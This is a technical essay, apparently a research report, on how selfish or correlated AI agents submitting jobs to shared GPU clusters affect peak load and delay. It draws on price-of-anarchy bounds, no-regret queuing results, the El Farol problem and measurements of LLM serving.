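| Servers differ in speed | 1.618 for two servers, 2 for three, then grows like log *m* ÷ log log *m* | Chen, Penna and Xu |
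| Two servers, with each job *s* times slower away from its favourite | (*s*³ + *s*² + *s* + 1) ÷ (*s*² + *s* + 1) | Chen, Penna and Xu |
| Jobs pass through several stages and join the least loaded server in each | between 2 − 1/*m* and 3 − 1/*m*, for *m* servers in the largest stage | Chen and Huang |

Deadlines are the usual reason a job can use only some slots, and they can double the peak even when all jobs are the same size. For example, suppose three jobs of size 1 share three hours. X must run in hour 1, Y can run in hour 1 or 2, and Z can run in hour 2 or 3. If X and Y run in hour 1 and Z runs in hour 2, Y gains nothing by joining Z, and Z gains nothing by moving to the empty hour 3 because it already runs alone. The peak is then 2, although running one job per hour would reduce it to 1.

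For a still higher peak, each movable job in the fullest slot needs an alternative slot that is nearly as full, the jobs in that slot need nearly full alternatives of their own, and so on down to empty slots. Extending the example this way takes 11 slots to reach three times the minimum and 49 to reach four times, which is why the ratio grows so slowly with *m*. In this construction, a job's permitted slots can be any set, but a release time and a deadline allow only consecutive hours, so the worst case for deadlines may be milder.

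When servers differ in speed, load means the time a server needs to finish its work. Suppose the slow server processes 1 unit of work per hour, the fast one processes 1.618, and two jobs have sizes 1 and 1.618. If the larger job is on the slow server and the smaller is on the fast one, the larger job finishes after 1.618 hours. It would take just as long if both jobs shared the fast server, so its agent has no reason to move it. With the jobs swapped, both finish after one hour. Chen and Huang also cite a limit on the price of anarchy. Up to a constant factor, it is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the fastest and slowest speeds. This is probably the more useful limit for a cluster with two or three generations of GPU.

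In the "favourite machine" case, the ratio has no fixed limit. Suppose two jobs each take one hour on their favourite server and ten hours on the other, and each is on the other's favourite. An agent that moved alone would face eleven hours instead of ten, so neither moves, and the last job finishes after ten hours instead of one. This could plausibly happen in AI serving because a server that has already processed a long prompt can cache the intermediate results and skip that work next time. Agreement would help a great deal here, unlike on identical slots. Chen, Penna and Xu prove that if agents can make joint moves that benefit everyone involved, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/*s*, or 1.1 in this example.

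An agent's task often has several stages, such as a model call, a search and another model call. In Chen and Huang's model, every job is ready at the start and passes through the same stages in order, and the overall goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. Any schedule must last at least as long as the largest job needs to pass through every stage, and at least as long as the slowest stage needs to process all the work. Chen and Huang show that agents who always join the least loaded server take at most the second of these times plus 2 − 1/*m* times the first. Their schedule therefore takes at most 3 − 1/*m* times as long as the best possible one, however many stages there are.

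One of their examples shows why these choices need not form an equilibrium. A job of size 10 goes ahead of a job of size 1 in the first stage, but the small job overtakes it in the second and delays it in the third. The large job finishes at 121.2, but would have finished at 113 if it had gone behind the small job from the start.

### When unfinished work carries over

In the load-balancing game, a crowded slot has no effect on the next one, but on a cluster, a refused request usually comes back and adds to later load. *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) models this carryover with routers that send packets to servers. The model works equally well for agents that send jobs.

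In each time step, each agent receives a new job with a fixed probability, its arrival rate. Every agent with unfinished jobs sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. Each server picks the oldest job it has received and completes it with a fixed probability, its service rate. Unfinished jobs go back to their agents, and each agent learns only whether its own job succeeded. The system is stable if the expected backlog always stays below some fixed number.

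Gaitonde and Tardos then ask how much more capacity the system needs to remain stable when agents choose for themselves than when a central scheduler assigns the jobs. This capacity ratio is close to what a cluster owner wants to know, which is how many extra GPUs selfish choice would require. It differs from the peak ratio because arrival rates are constant, so there is no evening rush, and because agents choose where to send a job but not when. Stability is also a weak requirement, since jobs may still wait for hours even if the backlog stays bounded.

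### Learning without regret

Gaitonde and Tardos assume only that each agent learns from its results well enough to have no regret, a standard condition in learning theory, and not that the agents reach an equilibrium. An agent's regret over a period is the number of jobs it would have completed by always using the best single server, minus the number it did complete. The comparison holds everything else fixed, including what the other agents did. If an agent completed 480 jobs in 1,000 steps and the best server would have completed 500, its regret is 20, or 0.02 per step. An agent has no regret if its regret per step tends to zero as the period gets longer. Well-known algorithms achieve this using only the results of their own choices.

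The main theorem is that agents with no regret keep the system stable if a central scheduler could handle twice the arrivals. The factor of two comes from considering how one server spends its time over a long period. When the server is working on old jobs, it is reducing the backlog. When it isn't, any agent with old jobs could have used it and would have had priority there, so an agent with no regret must have completed nearly as many jobs elsewhere as it could have there. Either way, the old backlog gets at least about half the capacity that a planner would have had for it.

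Capacity of less than double the arrival rate may not be enough, as an example from Gaitonde and Tardos shows. Ten agents each receive a job in 11% of steps, for a total of 1.1 jobs per step. One server completes a job in every step, and nine slow ones each succeed 9% of the time, so total capacity is 1.81 jobs per step. If all ten agents use the fast server, each completes a job in 10% of steps. This is better than the 9% they would get from a slow server, so no agent has any regret. Yet the backlog grows by a tenth of a job per step, even though capacity exceeds arrivals by 65%. As the number of agents increases, the surplus capacity that can be wasted this way approaches 100% of the arrival rate.

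### Patient agents need less

The ten agents are stuck because they judge each choice by its immediate result. In *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems*, Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) study agents who instead choose fixed probabilities of using each server to minimise the long-run growth of their own backlogs. At any equilibrium of this game, *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, times the capacity needed under central scheduling is enough.

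They explain the gain with two agents who each receive a job in 51% of steps. A fast server always succeeds, and a slow one succeeds 49% of the time. If both agents always use the fast server, each completes a job in half of the steps. That beats 49%, but together they receive 1.02 jobs per step and complete only 1, so their backlogs grow. If one agent sometimes uses the slow server, the other faces less competition and clears its jobs faster. The first agent is left with older jobs, so it gets priority more often when it returns to the fast server, and both backlogs stop growing. An agent that considers only immediate results never discovers this, because each visit to the slow server looks worse than using the fast one.

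The figure of 1.58 also cannot be lowered. Suppose there are equal numbers of identical agents and servers, and each busy agent picks a server at random. When these numbers are large, about 1/*e*, or 37%, of the servers receive nothing in a given step. The remaining 63% must handle all the arrivals, and 1/0.63 is about 1.58.

Both results depend on servers taking the oldest job first. If servers instead pick at random among the jobs they receive, Gaitonde and Tardos show that no fixed multiple of capacity is enough. In their example, many agents with few jobs saturate the good servers, and the agents with many jobs keep falling further behind. The surplus capacity needed to prevent this grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of agents, even if the agents are patient. Model services might not take the oldest job first. If a service treats a retry as a new request, the job loses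 its place each time the service refuses it.

### A small buffer changes the answer

In these models a server cannot hold a job for later, which is unrealistic for AI serving. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, let each server keep one job and work on it until it is done. An agent now counts its choice of server as a success when that server accepts the job. Abel and colleagues proved that capacity of three times the total arrival rate is enough if no agent's arrival rate exceeds one half, and that some cases need at least twice the total arrival rate. The threefold result does not require giving older jobs priority.

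Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, found that the capacity ratio is exactly 1/(1 − *λ*) if no agent's arrival rate is above *λ*, whatever rule servers use to choose among jobs. The ratio is 2 when agents get a new job in half of all steps, but only 1.01 when they get one in 1% of steps.

To sketch the proof, let *b* be the share of time the least busy server is occupied. An agent with a backlog could have placed a job there in the remaining 1 − *b* of steps. Since it has no regret, it must be placing jobs at nearly that rate or faster, so the longest backlog shrinks if *λ* is below 1 − *b*. Every server is busy at least a share *b* of the time, so the total backlog shrinks if arrivals are below *b* times capacity. When arrivals are below (1 − *λ*) times capacity, at least one of these conditions holds for any value of *b*. The full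 proof combines the two backlogs into a single quantity that must fall whenever it gets large.

The buffer gives agents a reason to spread out, which the ten agents lacked. A slow server with an empty buffer is certain to accept a job, while the crowded fast server rejects most jobs. With arrival rates of 11%, about 12% spare capacity would be enough.

The example that proves the bound tight has a single agent, which sends jobs at random to many slow servers and keeps running into its own earlier jobs, so competition no longer causes the worst case. The remaining loss therefore comes from crude learning, and it nearly disappears when many agents each send a little. In simulations, Abel and colleagues also found much less loss than the worst case. With three agents and three servers, backlogs started to grow steadily only when arrivals exceeded about 90% of capacity.

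This is the most encouraging theorem so far for a cluster with thousands of small users. But it applies to agents that learn over a long time under constant conditions, and an agent that sends jobs in bursts has a much higher arrival rate during a burst than its average rate.

### What a cluster would have to provide

These results apply only if agents can see or learn the load, can revise their choices, and suffer from the load they choose.

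Operators already have much of the information. *The Price of Anarchy in Disaggregated Inference* (Georgiou, 2026) describes NVIDIA's serving software Dynamo, in which a router tracks the active work and cached results on every server, and a planner collects queue lengths every 30 seconds. An operator could show these figures to agents. The load at a future hour, such as 3 a.m., is harder to show because it depends on jobs that nobody has submitted yet. Agents would need a booking system that shows how much of each hour's capacity is already booked.

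Agents that can't see the load may still learn it, but only after many choices. Abel and colleagues cite a guarantee that one standard algorithm's regret after *T* choices among *m* servers is at most √(*Tm* ln(*mT*/*η*)), except with probability *η*. With ten servers and *η* at 5%, the limit on average regret is 0.35 jobs per choice after 1,000 choices, which guarantees almost nothing, and 0.04 after 100,000. Learning may be faster in practice, but the theory still fits a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls per task far better than a team that starts one training run a month.

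For jobs that haven't started, an operator can easily let agents cancel and rebook without charge, and can process these changes one at a time, as the equilibrium argument requires. Moving a running job is harder, since it may lose its progress or cached results. But even without revisions, a bound of 2 − 1/*m* holds on identical slots if agents choose in turn, seeing the current loads.

An operator can make agents suffer from load by letting crowded slots run slowly or by charging more for them. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Google allocates shared training capacity internally through a marketplace with dynamic prices. The penalty may need to be large. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (Baudin, Scarsini and Venel, 2023) considers agents who prefer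 to hold their jobs back but incur a penalty for jobs that miss the end of a period, and proves that the system is stable if this penalty is large enough.

The peak is still bounded if agents ignore small differences in load. Suppose all jobs are small and an agent moves only when moving would cut the load it faces by at least 10%. By the reasoning in step 3, every other slot is then at least about 90% as full as the fullest one, so the peak is at most about 11% above the average.

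Agents that don't respond to load can raise the peak much more. As with fixed off-peak prices, they may all end up in the same hour, making the peak 24 times the minimum possible over a 24-hour day. Even if only agents with 10% of the day's work pick the same hour regardless of load, that hour carries at least 2.4 times the average, and the other agents can't bring it below that by avoiding the hour.

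## Calculating the peak when agents choose at random or choose alike

The bounds on the peak don't apply when agents all submit at once without seeing the load. The agents have to pick slots by some rule, and the peak depends on how similar their picks are.

The example here is a small cluster with ten slots and 100 agents. Each agent has one job of the same size, so the lowest achievable peak is 10 jobs in a slot. Every pure equilibrium reaches that peak because the jobs are equal. The cluster has no base load, and refused jobs are not resubmitted. With these simplifications, the results are useful for comparing kinds of behaviour but not for forecasting the load on a real service.

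### Independent random choice

If each agent picks one of the ten slots at random, with equal probability, the result is a mixed equilibrium, like the coin tosses in the four-agent example. Each agent expects a load of 10.9, including its own job, whichever slot it picks. *Which Is the Worst-Case Nash Equilibrium?* (Lücking, Mavronicolas and colleagues, 2003) cites a proof that, on identical slots, this is the only equilibrium in which every agent has some chance of picking every slot.

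Each slot has an average load of 10, but the chance of getting exactly ten jobs in every slot is about 1 in 42 million. The load of a single slot has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, and the fullest of ten slots will usually be well above average. For *N* jobs in *T* slots, Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin*, proves that as *N* grows the expected peak approaches

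*N*/*T* + *z* × √(*N*/*T*),

where *z* is the expected value of the highest of *T* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten slots *z* is about 1.54, so the expected peak is 10 + 1.54 × 3.16, or 14.9.

That formula is exact only in the limit, and 100 jobs may be too few for it to be accurate. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *Balls in Boxes*, recommend using the Poisson distribution to approximate the chance that one slot gets at most *m* jobs, then treating the slots as independent. One slot gets at most 15 jobs with probability 0.951, so all ten do with probability of about 0.951¹⁰, or 0.61. Repeating this for every value of *m* gives an expected peak of 15.1. Both methods give a peak ratio of about 1.5. The peak is 20 or more in roughly one run out of 50.

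With 10,000 jobs in the same ten slots, Michelen's formula gives a peak of 1,000 + 1.54 × 31.6, or about 1,049 jobs, for a peak ratio of 1.05. Independent choices partly cancel out, so the typical deviation from the average load grows only with the square root of the number of jobs, while the average itself grows in proportion to that number. A hundred times as many jobs therefore cuts the relative excess to a tenth.

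More slots make the peak worse, but only slowly. For 24 slots, *z* is about 1.95, so if 2,400 jobs each pick an hour of the day at random, the busiest hour gets about 120 jobs, compared with an average of 100.

Random choice raises the peak by a much larger factor when there are about as many jobs as slots, so it is a much bigger problem for a handful of large training runs than for millions of small requests. Ten jobs choosing at random among ten slots have an expected peak of 2.75, while a planner would get 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used *m* jobs on *m* links to show that the price of anarchy over mixed equilibria grows at least as fast as log *m* ÷ log log *m*. Chen and colleagues list this as the exact growth rate for identical machines, whereas the price of anarchy for pure equilibria always stays below 2. The growth for mixed equilibria is slow, and 1,000 jobs choosing at random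 among 1,000 slots have an expected peak of only five or six.

The peak is much lower if each job looks at two randomly drawn slots and joins the emptier one. Raab and Steger's *Balls into Bins* cites a result that, with *m* jobs and *m* slots, the peak then grows only like log log *m*. The jobs must arrive one after another and see the current loads, so this does not help agents that all submit at once.

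The 1.5 figure for the 100-job cluster is a lower bound on its price of anarchy over mixed equilibria, because another mixed equilibrium could be worse. Lücking and colleagues studied the conjecture that an equilibrium in which every agent uses every slot is always the worst one. They proved it for an even number of equal jobs on two identical slots, among other cases. Fischer and Vöcking, in *On the Structure and Complexity of Worst-Case Equilibria*, later found a counterexample with jobs of different sizes.

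### When a group picks the same slot

Now suppose a fraction *f* of the agents are synchronised and all pick the same slot. The peak depends on what the other agents do.

If the others spread evenly over all *T* slots without looking, the crowded slot holds the group's *fN* jobs plus its normal share of the rest, (1 − *f*)*N*/*T*. Dividing by the lowest achievable peak, *N*/*T*, gives

peak ratio = 1 + *f*(*T* − 1).

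With *f* = 0.1 and ten slots, the crowded slot holds 10 + 9 = 19 jobs, and the ratio is 1.9. (If the other 90 agents choose at random instead of spreading evenly, the expected peak is only slightly higher.)

If the others see the crowd and avoid it, the crowded slot holds only the group's own jobs, and

peak ratio = max(1, *fT*).

A group of 10% then doesn't raise the peak, because its ten jobs are exactly one slot's fair share, but a group of 30% still triples it.

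| Behaviour, with ten slots | Peak ratio, 100 jobs | Peak ratio, 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Any pure equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone chooses at random | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 10% choose alike, the rest avoid them | 1 | 1 |
| 10% choose alike, the rest spread evenly | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 30% choose alike, the rest avoid them | 3 | 3 |
| 30% choose alike, the rest spread evenly | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Everyone chooses alike | 10 | 10 |

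Adding agents reduces the excess peak load from random choice, but not the excess from choosing alike. With 10,000 agents, a group of 54 that always picks the same slot adds as much to the peak as the whole population choosing at random.

Choosing alike can also raise the peak more than selfishness does. With ten slots, the worst pure equilibrium across all mixes of job sizes has a peak ratio of 1.82. A group of 10% of agents choosing the same slot exceeds that if the others don't react. This crowding is not an equilibrium, because any member of the group could cut the load it faces from 19 to 10 by moving alone to another slot.

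A level base load would lower these ratios. With ten extra units in every slot, the planner's peak would be 20 and the crowded slot would hold 29, so the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.45. The peak could be higher if the agents crowded into a slot that was already busy, or if refused jobs came back.

### Blocs, and the number of independent decisions

Agents may also fall into several blocs, with everyone in a bloc choosing the same slot. If ten blocs of equal size each pick one of ten slots at random, the expected peak ratio is 2.75, the same as for ten jobs in ten slots, however many members each bloc has. With only two blocs, the expected ratio is 5.5, because even when they pick different slots, as they do nine times out of ten, each of those slots holds half of all the work. If most agents on a cluster ran on a few models, and copies of a model chose alike, the number of models would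 matter more than the number of agents. Whether copies do choose alike is a question for experiments.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* points out that agents running the same program do not necessarily act as a bloc. Ten thousand copies of a program that picks a slot at random behave like independent agents if each copy makes its own draw.

Agents can also bunch together by reacting at the same moment, as in the household games, and random timing does not rule this out. Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, studies agents that keep revising their choices, with a random group of them moving at each step. Almost every time, each agent in the group picks the slot that looks best given the current loads. His argument can be followed with 99 equal jobs in ten slots, nine of which hold ten jobs and one of which holds nine:

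1. All ten jobs in one of the fuller slots move to the slot with nine. Each expects to find a load of ten there, including itself, which is no worse than before. Instead the slot ends up with 19 jobs, and the slot they left is empty.
2. The empty slot is now the best choice for every agent. If they all move at once, it holds all 99 jobs.

The peak is then 9.9 times the minimum. Penna proves that the long-run share of time spent in such pile-ups does not fall to zero as the agents' error rate approaches zero. That share could be tiny, since particular agents have to move at the same time by chance.

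### Why a small correlation matters

Groups and blocs are clear-cut cases. More often, perhaps, agents will just be slightly more likely than chance to agree. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* derives a formula for this. Suppose that each of *N* agents picks a given slot with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' decisions about that slot, so that 0 means independence and 1 means they always decide alike. Each agent alone contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the slot's load. Each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs adds *r* times as much, and the total is

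variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

With 10,000 agents and ten slots, *p* is 0.1. If the agents are independent, the variance is 900 and the standard deviation is 30 jobs. If *r* is 0.01, the bracketed term is about 101 and the standard deviation rises to about 300 jobs.

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any one pair of agents. Two agents pick the same one of ten slots 10% of the time if they choose independently, and 10.9% of the time with this correlation. The effect on the peak is still large because 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs.

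Adding more agents also no longer smooths the load. For large *N*, the standard deviation grows in proportion to *N*, as the average does, and with *r* = 0.01 it stays at about 30% of the average. The load from the 10,000 agents fluctuates as much, relative to its average, as the load from 99 independent agents would.

The variance does not determine the peak, because the same correlation can arise in different ways:

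- The agents may form 100 independent blocs of 100. This is the 100-job cluster with every job a hundred times larger, so the expected peak is about 1,510.
- Each agent may have a 10% chance of following a shared signal that names a random slot, and otherwise choose for itself. About 1,000 agents then follow the signal, and the named slot holds about 1,900 jobs.

Both cases have a standard deviation of about 300 jobs per slot, but their peak ratios are 1.5 and 1.9. The ratio would have been 1.05 if the agents had chosen independently.

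When agents form independent blocs, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the sum of the squared bloc sizes. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, uses that sum to compare ways of dividing seven agents. The sum is 49 if all seven move together, but 19 if they split into blocs of 3, 3 and 1. Johnson argues that overload then depends largely on whether the blocs fit within the capacity.

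Correlation can also be negative, which lowers the peak. If *r* is −1/(*N* − 1), the variance is zero and every slot always gets its exact share. Agents could achieve this by taking numbered turns, although they would need some way to agree on the numbers.

### The El Farol problem and limited capacity

So far every agent has had to run its job in one of the slots, but an agent may be able to stay away when it expects a crowd. The standard model of that choice, named after the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, comes from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994). Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They know only the attendance in past weeks.

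Any forecast that they all share will be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowded one. Suppose they all predict that attendance will be the same as last week. After a quiet week all 100 go, the next week nobody does, and the cycle repeats. Average attendance is 50, which would not overcrowd the bar, but the bar is overcrowded every second week.

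Arthur simulated people who forecast attendance in different ways. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each person a random handful. Everyone acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always settled at 60. About 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60, and the rest predicted fewer.

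That result depends on the variety of rules. Arthur notes that if every rule always predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. He leaves readers to consider the case where everyone has the same set of rules. They would all agree on which rule had the best record, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 each week.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* uses a random rule as its benchmark. If *N* agents share a capacity of *C*, each requests a unit with probability *C*/*N*, so expected demand equals capacity. Demand still exceeds capacity 25.9% of the time with three agents and one unit, and 31.25% of the time with four agents and two units.

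Selfish agents would not necessarily keep to this rule. In the version of the game used there, an agent wins by requesting when there is room or by staying out when there is an overload. With three agents and one unit, an agent whose two rivals follow the *C*/*N* rule wins with probability 4/9 by requesting and only 1/9 by staying out, so it should request more often. In the equilibrium where all three use the same probability, each requests with probability one half, and overload occurs 50% of the time. With 100 agents and 60 units, the equilibrium probability is about 0.61, close to the rule's 0.60.

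The *C*/*N* rule does not prevent overload in large groups. With 100 agents and 60 units, demand exceeds capacity about 46% of the time, though usually by only a few units. To make overload rare, an operator must keep some capacity in reserve. If each of the 100 agents requests with probability 0.5, overload occurs less than 2% of the time, and an average of ten units go unused. With 10,000 independent agents and 6,000 units, a probability of 0.59 keeps overload to about 2% of the time and leaves an average of only 100 units unused. If those agents instead act as 100 blocs of 100 (a correlation of about 0.01), the probability must drop to 0.5 to keep overload similarly rare, and the average number of unused units rises to 1,000.

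## Measurements of AI serving: where the convex cost assumption fails

The number of jobs in the busiest slot doesn't measure the cost of crowding. The household theorems assume a convex cost, so each added unit of load raises the cost at least as much as the one before. But on a GPU serving a language model, the first request adds the most to the cost, the next few dozen add little, and then delay climbs suddenly.

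### How a GPU serves requests

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of serving a request. During prefill, the server processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in the KV cache. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the stored results instead of processing the prompt again. The speed of arithmetic limits prefill, while the speed of reading memory limits decoding.

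Each decoding step has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many requests. Servers therefore group requests into a batch and add one token to every answer at each step. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, fitted a formula to latency data for two generations of NVIDIA GPU. With *x* tokens in each prompt, *y* tokens in each answer and *B* requests in the batch,

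latency = (*ax*² + *bx* + *c*) + *y* × (*d* + *eB* + *fBx*).

The first bracket is the prefill time and the second is the time for one decoding step. The constants *a* to *f* depend on the hardware.

Each decoding step takes a fixed time, *d*, plus some time for each request in the batch. The machine time per token is therefore *d*/*B* + *e* + *fx*, which falls as the batch size, *B*, grows. Suppose *d* is 20 milliseconds and each request adds half a millisecond. A request alone takes 20.5 milliseconds per token. In a batch of 64, each step takes 52 milliseconds, so the user waits about 2.5 times as long for each token, but the machine time per token falls by a factor of about 25, to 0.8 milliseconds.

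In this formula, convexity fails only at the first request, because each later request adds the same amount. But the average cost per request keeps falling, and users who split the cost respond to the average.

### A load test from idle to saturation

Georgiou measured the whole range on three servers with eight B200 GPUs each, running NVIDIA's Dynamo software. One server handled prefill and two handled decoding for the model Nemotron-4-340B. A test program kept a fixed number of requests in progress by sending a new one whenever one finished. The GPU time in the table is the number of GPUs, 24, divided by the throughput. 1% of requests waited longer than the times shown.

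| Requests in progress | Completed per second | GPU-seconds per request | Wait for first token | Gap between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 | 18 | 0.17 s | 21.9 ms |
| 32 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.28 s | 21.9 ms |
| 96 | 15.3 | 1.6 | 0.54 s | 22.5 ms |
| 128 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 16.2 s | 22.6 ms |
| 256 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 83.2 s | 22.3 ms |
| 512 | 18.0 | 1.3 | 113 s | 22.2 ms |

As the load rose from 8 to 96 requests, the GPU time per request fell by more than 90%, and users would hardly have noticed a difference. At 128 requests, throughput rose by only 8%, but the wait for the first token was 30 times as long. The single prefill server had reached saturation, the load beyond which it could not keep up. The decoding servers still had spare capacity, so the gap between tokens stayed the same.

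Latency rose first for the slowest requests. The average time per request, calculated as the number in progress divided by the throughput, was roughly 6 seconds with 96 requests in progress, 8 with 128 and 28 with 512. The test also capped the queue by never having more than 512 requests in progress. If users kept sending work regardless of the queue, it would grow without limit.

An agent that judges load by delay therefore gets almost no warning before saturation. In the household models, by contrast, users leave busy hours long before the system is full because the price rises.

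### When sharing a cost makes crowding attractive

When users split a fixed cost, each pays less as more users join. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues give an extreme example in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. Suppose *N* agents share a server that costs *N*, while an equally good one costs 1. Each agent pays 1 and would also pay 1 if it moved to the cheaper server alone, so no agent gains by moving, even though each would pay only 1/*N* if they all moved together. The group pays *N* times as much as necessary, and the price of anarchy for cost is *N*.

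Cost sharing can also produce a very high peak without raising the total cost. Suppose a server has room for every job and each hour of use has the same fixed cost, split among the users in that hour. If two hours are in use, an agent in the emptier one pays less by joining the fuller one. This holds even if both are equally full, because the move adds a user to share the cost. In any pure equilibrium, every job therefore runs in the same hour. That is also the cheapest schedule, so the price of anarchy for cost is 1, but over a 24-hour day the peak ratio is 24.

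Delay makes sharing a slot less attractive, but not always enough to spread agents out. Suppose 20 agents choose between two slots. In a slot with *n* users, each agent's cost is 100/*n*, its share of the fixed cost, plus *n* for delay.

- If the agents split 10–10, each bears 10 + 10 = 20. Moving would raise that to 20.1, so they stay.
- If all 20 are in one slot, each bears 5 + 20 = 25. An agent that moved alone would bear 101, so they also stay.

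The crowded equilibrium has twice the peak and costs 25% more. At least six agents would have to move together for all of them to gain.

The best equilibrium in such games is much better than the worst. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that when agents split a fixed cost equally, some equilibrium costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* times the optimum for *N* agents, or about 5.2 times for 100 agents. Agents reach such an equilibrium if they start from the planner's schedule and move one at a time whenever they gain, so an operator can avoid the worst outcomes by proposing a good starting schedule. The guarantee also holds when options have limited capacity. It fails if the cost is split in proportion to unequal weights, such as users' traffic, because even the best equilibrium can then cost a multiple of the optimum proportional to *N*.

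These incentives apply to teams that rent a cluster and split the bill. A customer who pays a fixed price per token gets none of the savings from a fuller batch, only the extra delay.

### Crowding towards a warm cache

Cached results can attract customers who pay per token too, because caching shortens the wait. Requests that begin with the same text, such as long instructions, can share the stored results for that text. In tests by Harris and colleagues, serving requests in order of what users would pay for priority, regardless of shared text, raised average latency by up to 12 times.

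Dynamo's router weighs this benefit against load. A server's score is the number of prompt blocks it would still have to process plus the number of blocks it is already working on, and the router picks the server with the lowest score. (The weight on the first number is adjustable; here it is 1.) Suppose a prompt is 100 blocks long, and server A has 80 of those blocks cached while server B has none. A's score is 20 plus its current load, and B's is 100 plus its current load. Similar requests keep going to A until it has 80 more blocks of work than B. Once B has served one of these requests, it has the same text cached and A loses its advantage.

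This crowding is limited because agents leave a slot that gets too full. If a cached prompt is worth at most *s* units of load to an agent with a job of size *w*, the agent will move when its slot's load exceeds another's by more than *w* + *s*. At equilibrium, the peak therefore exceeds the average load by less than *w* + *s*. This gap is small on a busy server, unless the cached text makes up most of the work.

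### Requests that slow their neighbours

The cost of a batch can also depend on which requests share it. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (Yao and Zhou, 2026) models a server on which the request with the most stored tokens sets the cost of each decoding step. The GPU processes the requests in parallel, so a short request waits for a long one to finish its part of the step.

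In this model, the total cost of a schedule is the sum of a part fixed by the workload, a part proportional to the number of steps, and an excess caused by mixing long and short requests. If requests in the same batch never differ by more than *α* tokens of progress, the excess is at most *α* times the total number of tokens, in the model's units. A small *α* therefore limits how much one request can raise another's cost, but it may leave places in the batch empty.

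Yao and Zhou propose a scheduler that adds short jobs to batches of long ones only when the limit allows. They prove that it achieves at least three quarters of the best throughput under the same limit. The guarantee is weakest when *α* is half the length of the longest request, and rises toward 100% as *α* becomes very small or approaches that length. Always serving the longest jobs first also stays within the limit, but for large batches it guarantees no more than about half of the best throughput.

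If users split such a cost equally, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose there are two servers and two users, one with a short request that costs 1 alone and one with a long request that costs 10 alone. On the same server the requests cost 10 together, so each user pays 5. The user with the short request would pay only 1 on the other server, so they move. The user with the long request then pays 10, and follows to get back to 5. Under a fixed price per token, the user with the long request has no reason to follow, though the user with the short one still has a reason to leave.

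The strength of the effect depends on the hardware. In McDougall and Sankaralingam's formula, step time grows with the stored context of the whole batch (the term *fBx*), which suggests that a long request adds to the step time but does not determine it alone. Yao and Zhou acknowledge that no single latency formula is valid for all serving systems.

### Queueing delay has no upper limit

In queueing theory, if requests arrive at random and take random times to serve, a server with capacity *u* and load *x* has an average delay of 1/(*u* − *x*). With a capacity of 1, the delay is 2 at half load, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Delay is convex in load, but it rises too steeply near capacity to meet the limit on steepness that gives the household theorems their small constants.

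The steepness of the delay function largely determines the price of anarchy for total delay. For very small users who each pick the fastest option, Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proves that it is at most 1.33 if delay is a linear function of load, 1.63 if it is quadratic and 1.90 if it is cubic. More complicated networks don't make it any worse. For queueing delay,

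price of anarchy ≤ ½ × (1 + √(*u*/(*u* − *R*))),

where *R* is the total traffic and *u* is the capacity of the smallest server. The bound is 1.21 when traffic is 50% of that capacity, 2.08 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%, and no lower bound is possible. It assumes that even the smallest server could carry all the traffic.

An example with one server and one slow alternative reaches the bound. The server has a capacity of 1, the total traffic is 0.99, and the alternative always takes 100 units of time. If everyone uses the server, its delay is also 100, so nobody gains by switching. A planner would move 0.09 of the 0.99 units of traffic to the alternative, which cuts the delay on the server from 100 to 10. The total delay, weighted by traffic, falls from 99 to 18, a ratio of 5.5.

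Yet selfish choice raises the load on the server by only 10%, from 0.90 to 0.99. Near saturation, a small excess in load can cause a very large loss, unlike in the household examples, where a large peak could come with only a small loss in cost.

*The Price of Anarchy in an Exponential Multi-Server* (Haviv and Roughgarden, 2006) drops the assumption that one server could handle the whole load. If agents choose without seeing the queues and all servers are identical, the price of anarchy for average delay is 1, even close to full load. If server speeds differ, the price of anarchy is at most the number of servers a planner would use, and this bound is tight.

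In their worst case, rerouting a few jobs would remove most of the delay. Suppose 1,000 jobs arrive per minute. One server can handle 1,001.1 per minute, and three others can handle 1.1 each. If every job uses the fast server, the average delay is 0.91 minutes, the same as on an empty slow server, so nobody gains by switching. Moving three of the 1,000 jobs each minute, one to each slow server, would reduce the average to 0.27 minutes. The average delay under selfish routing is therefore 3.3 times as long.

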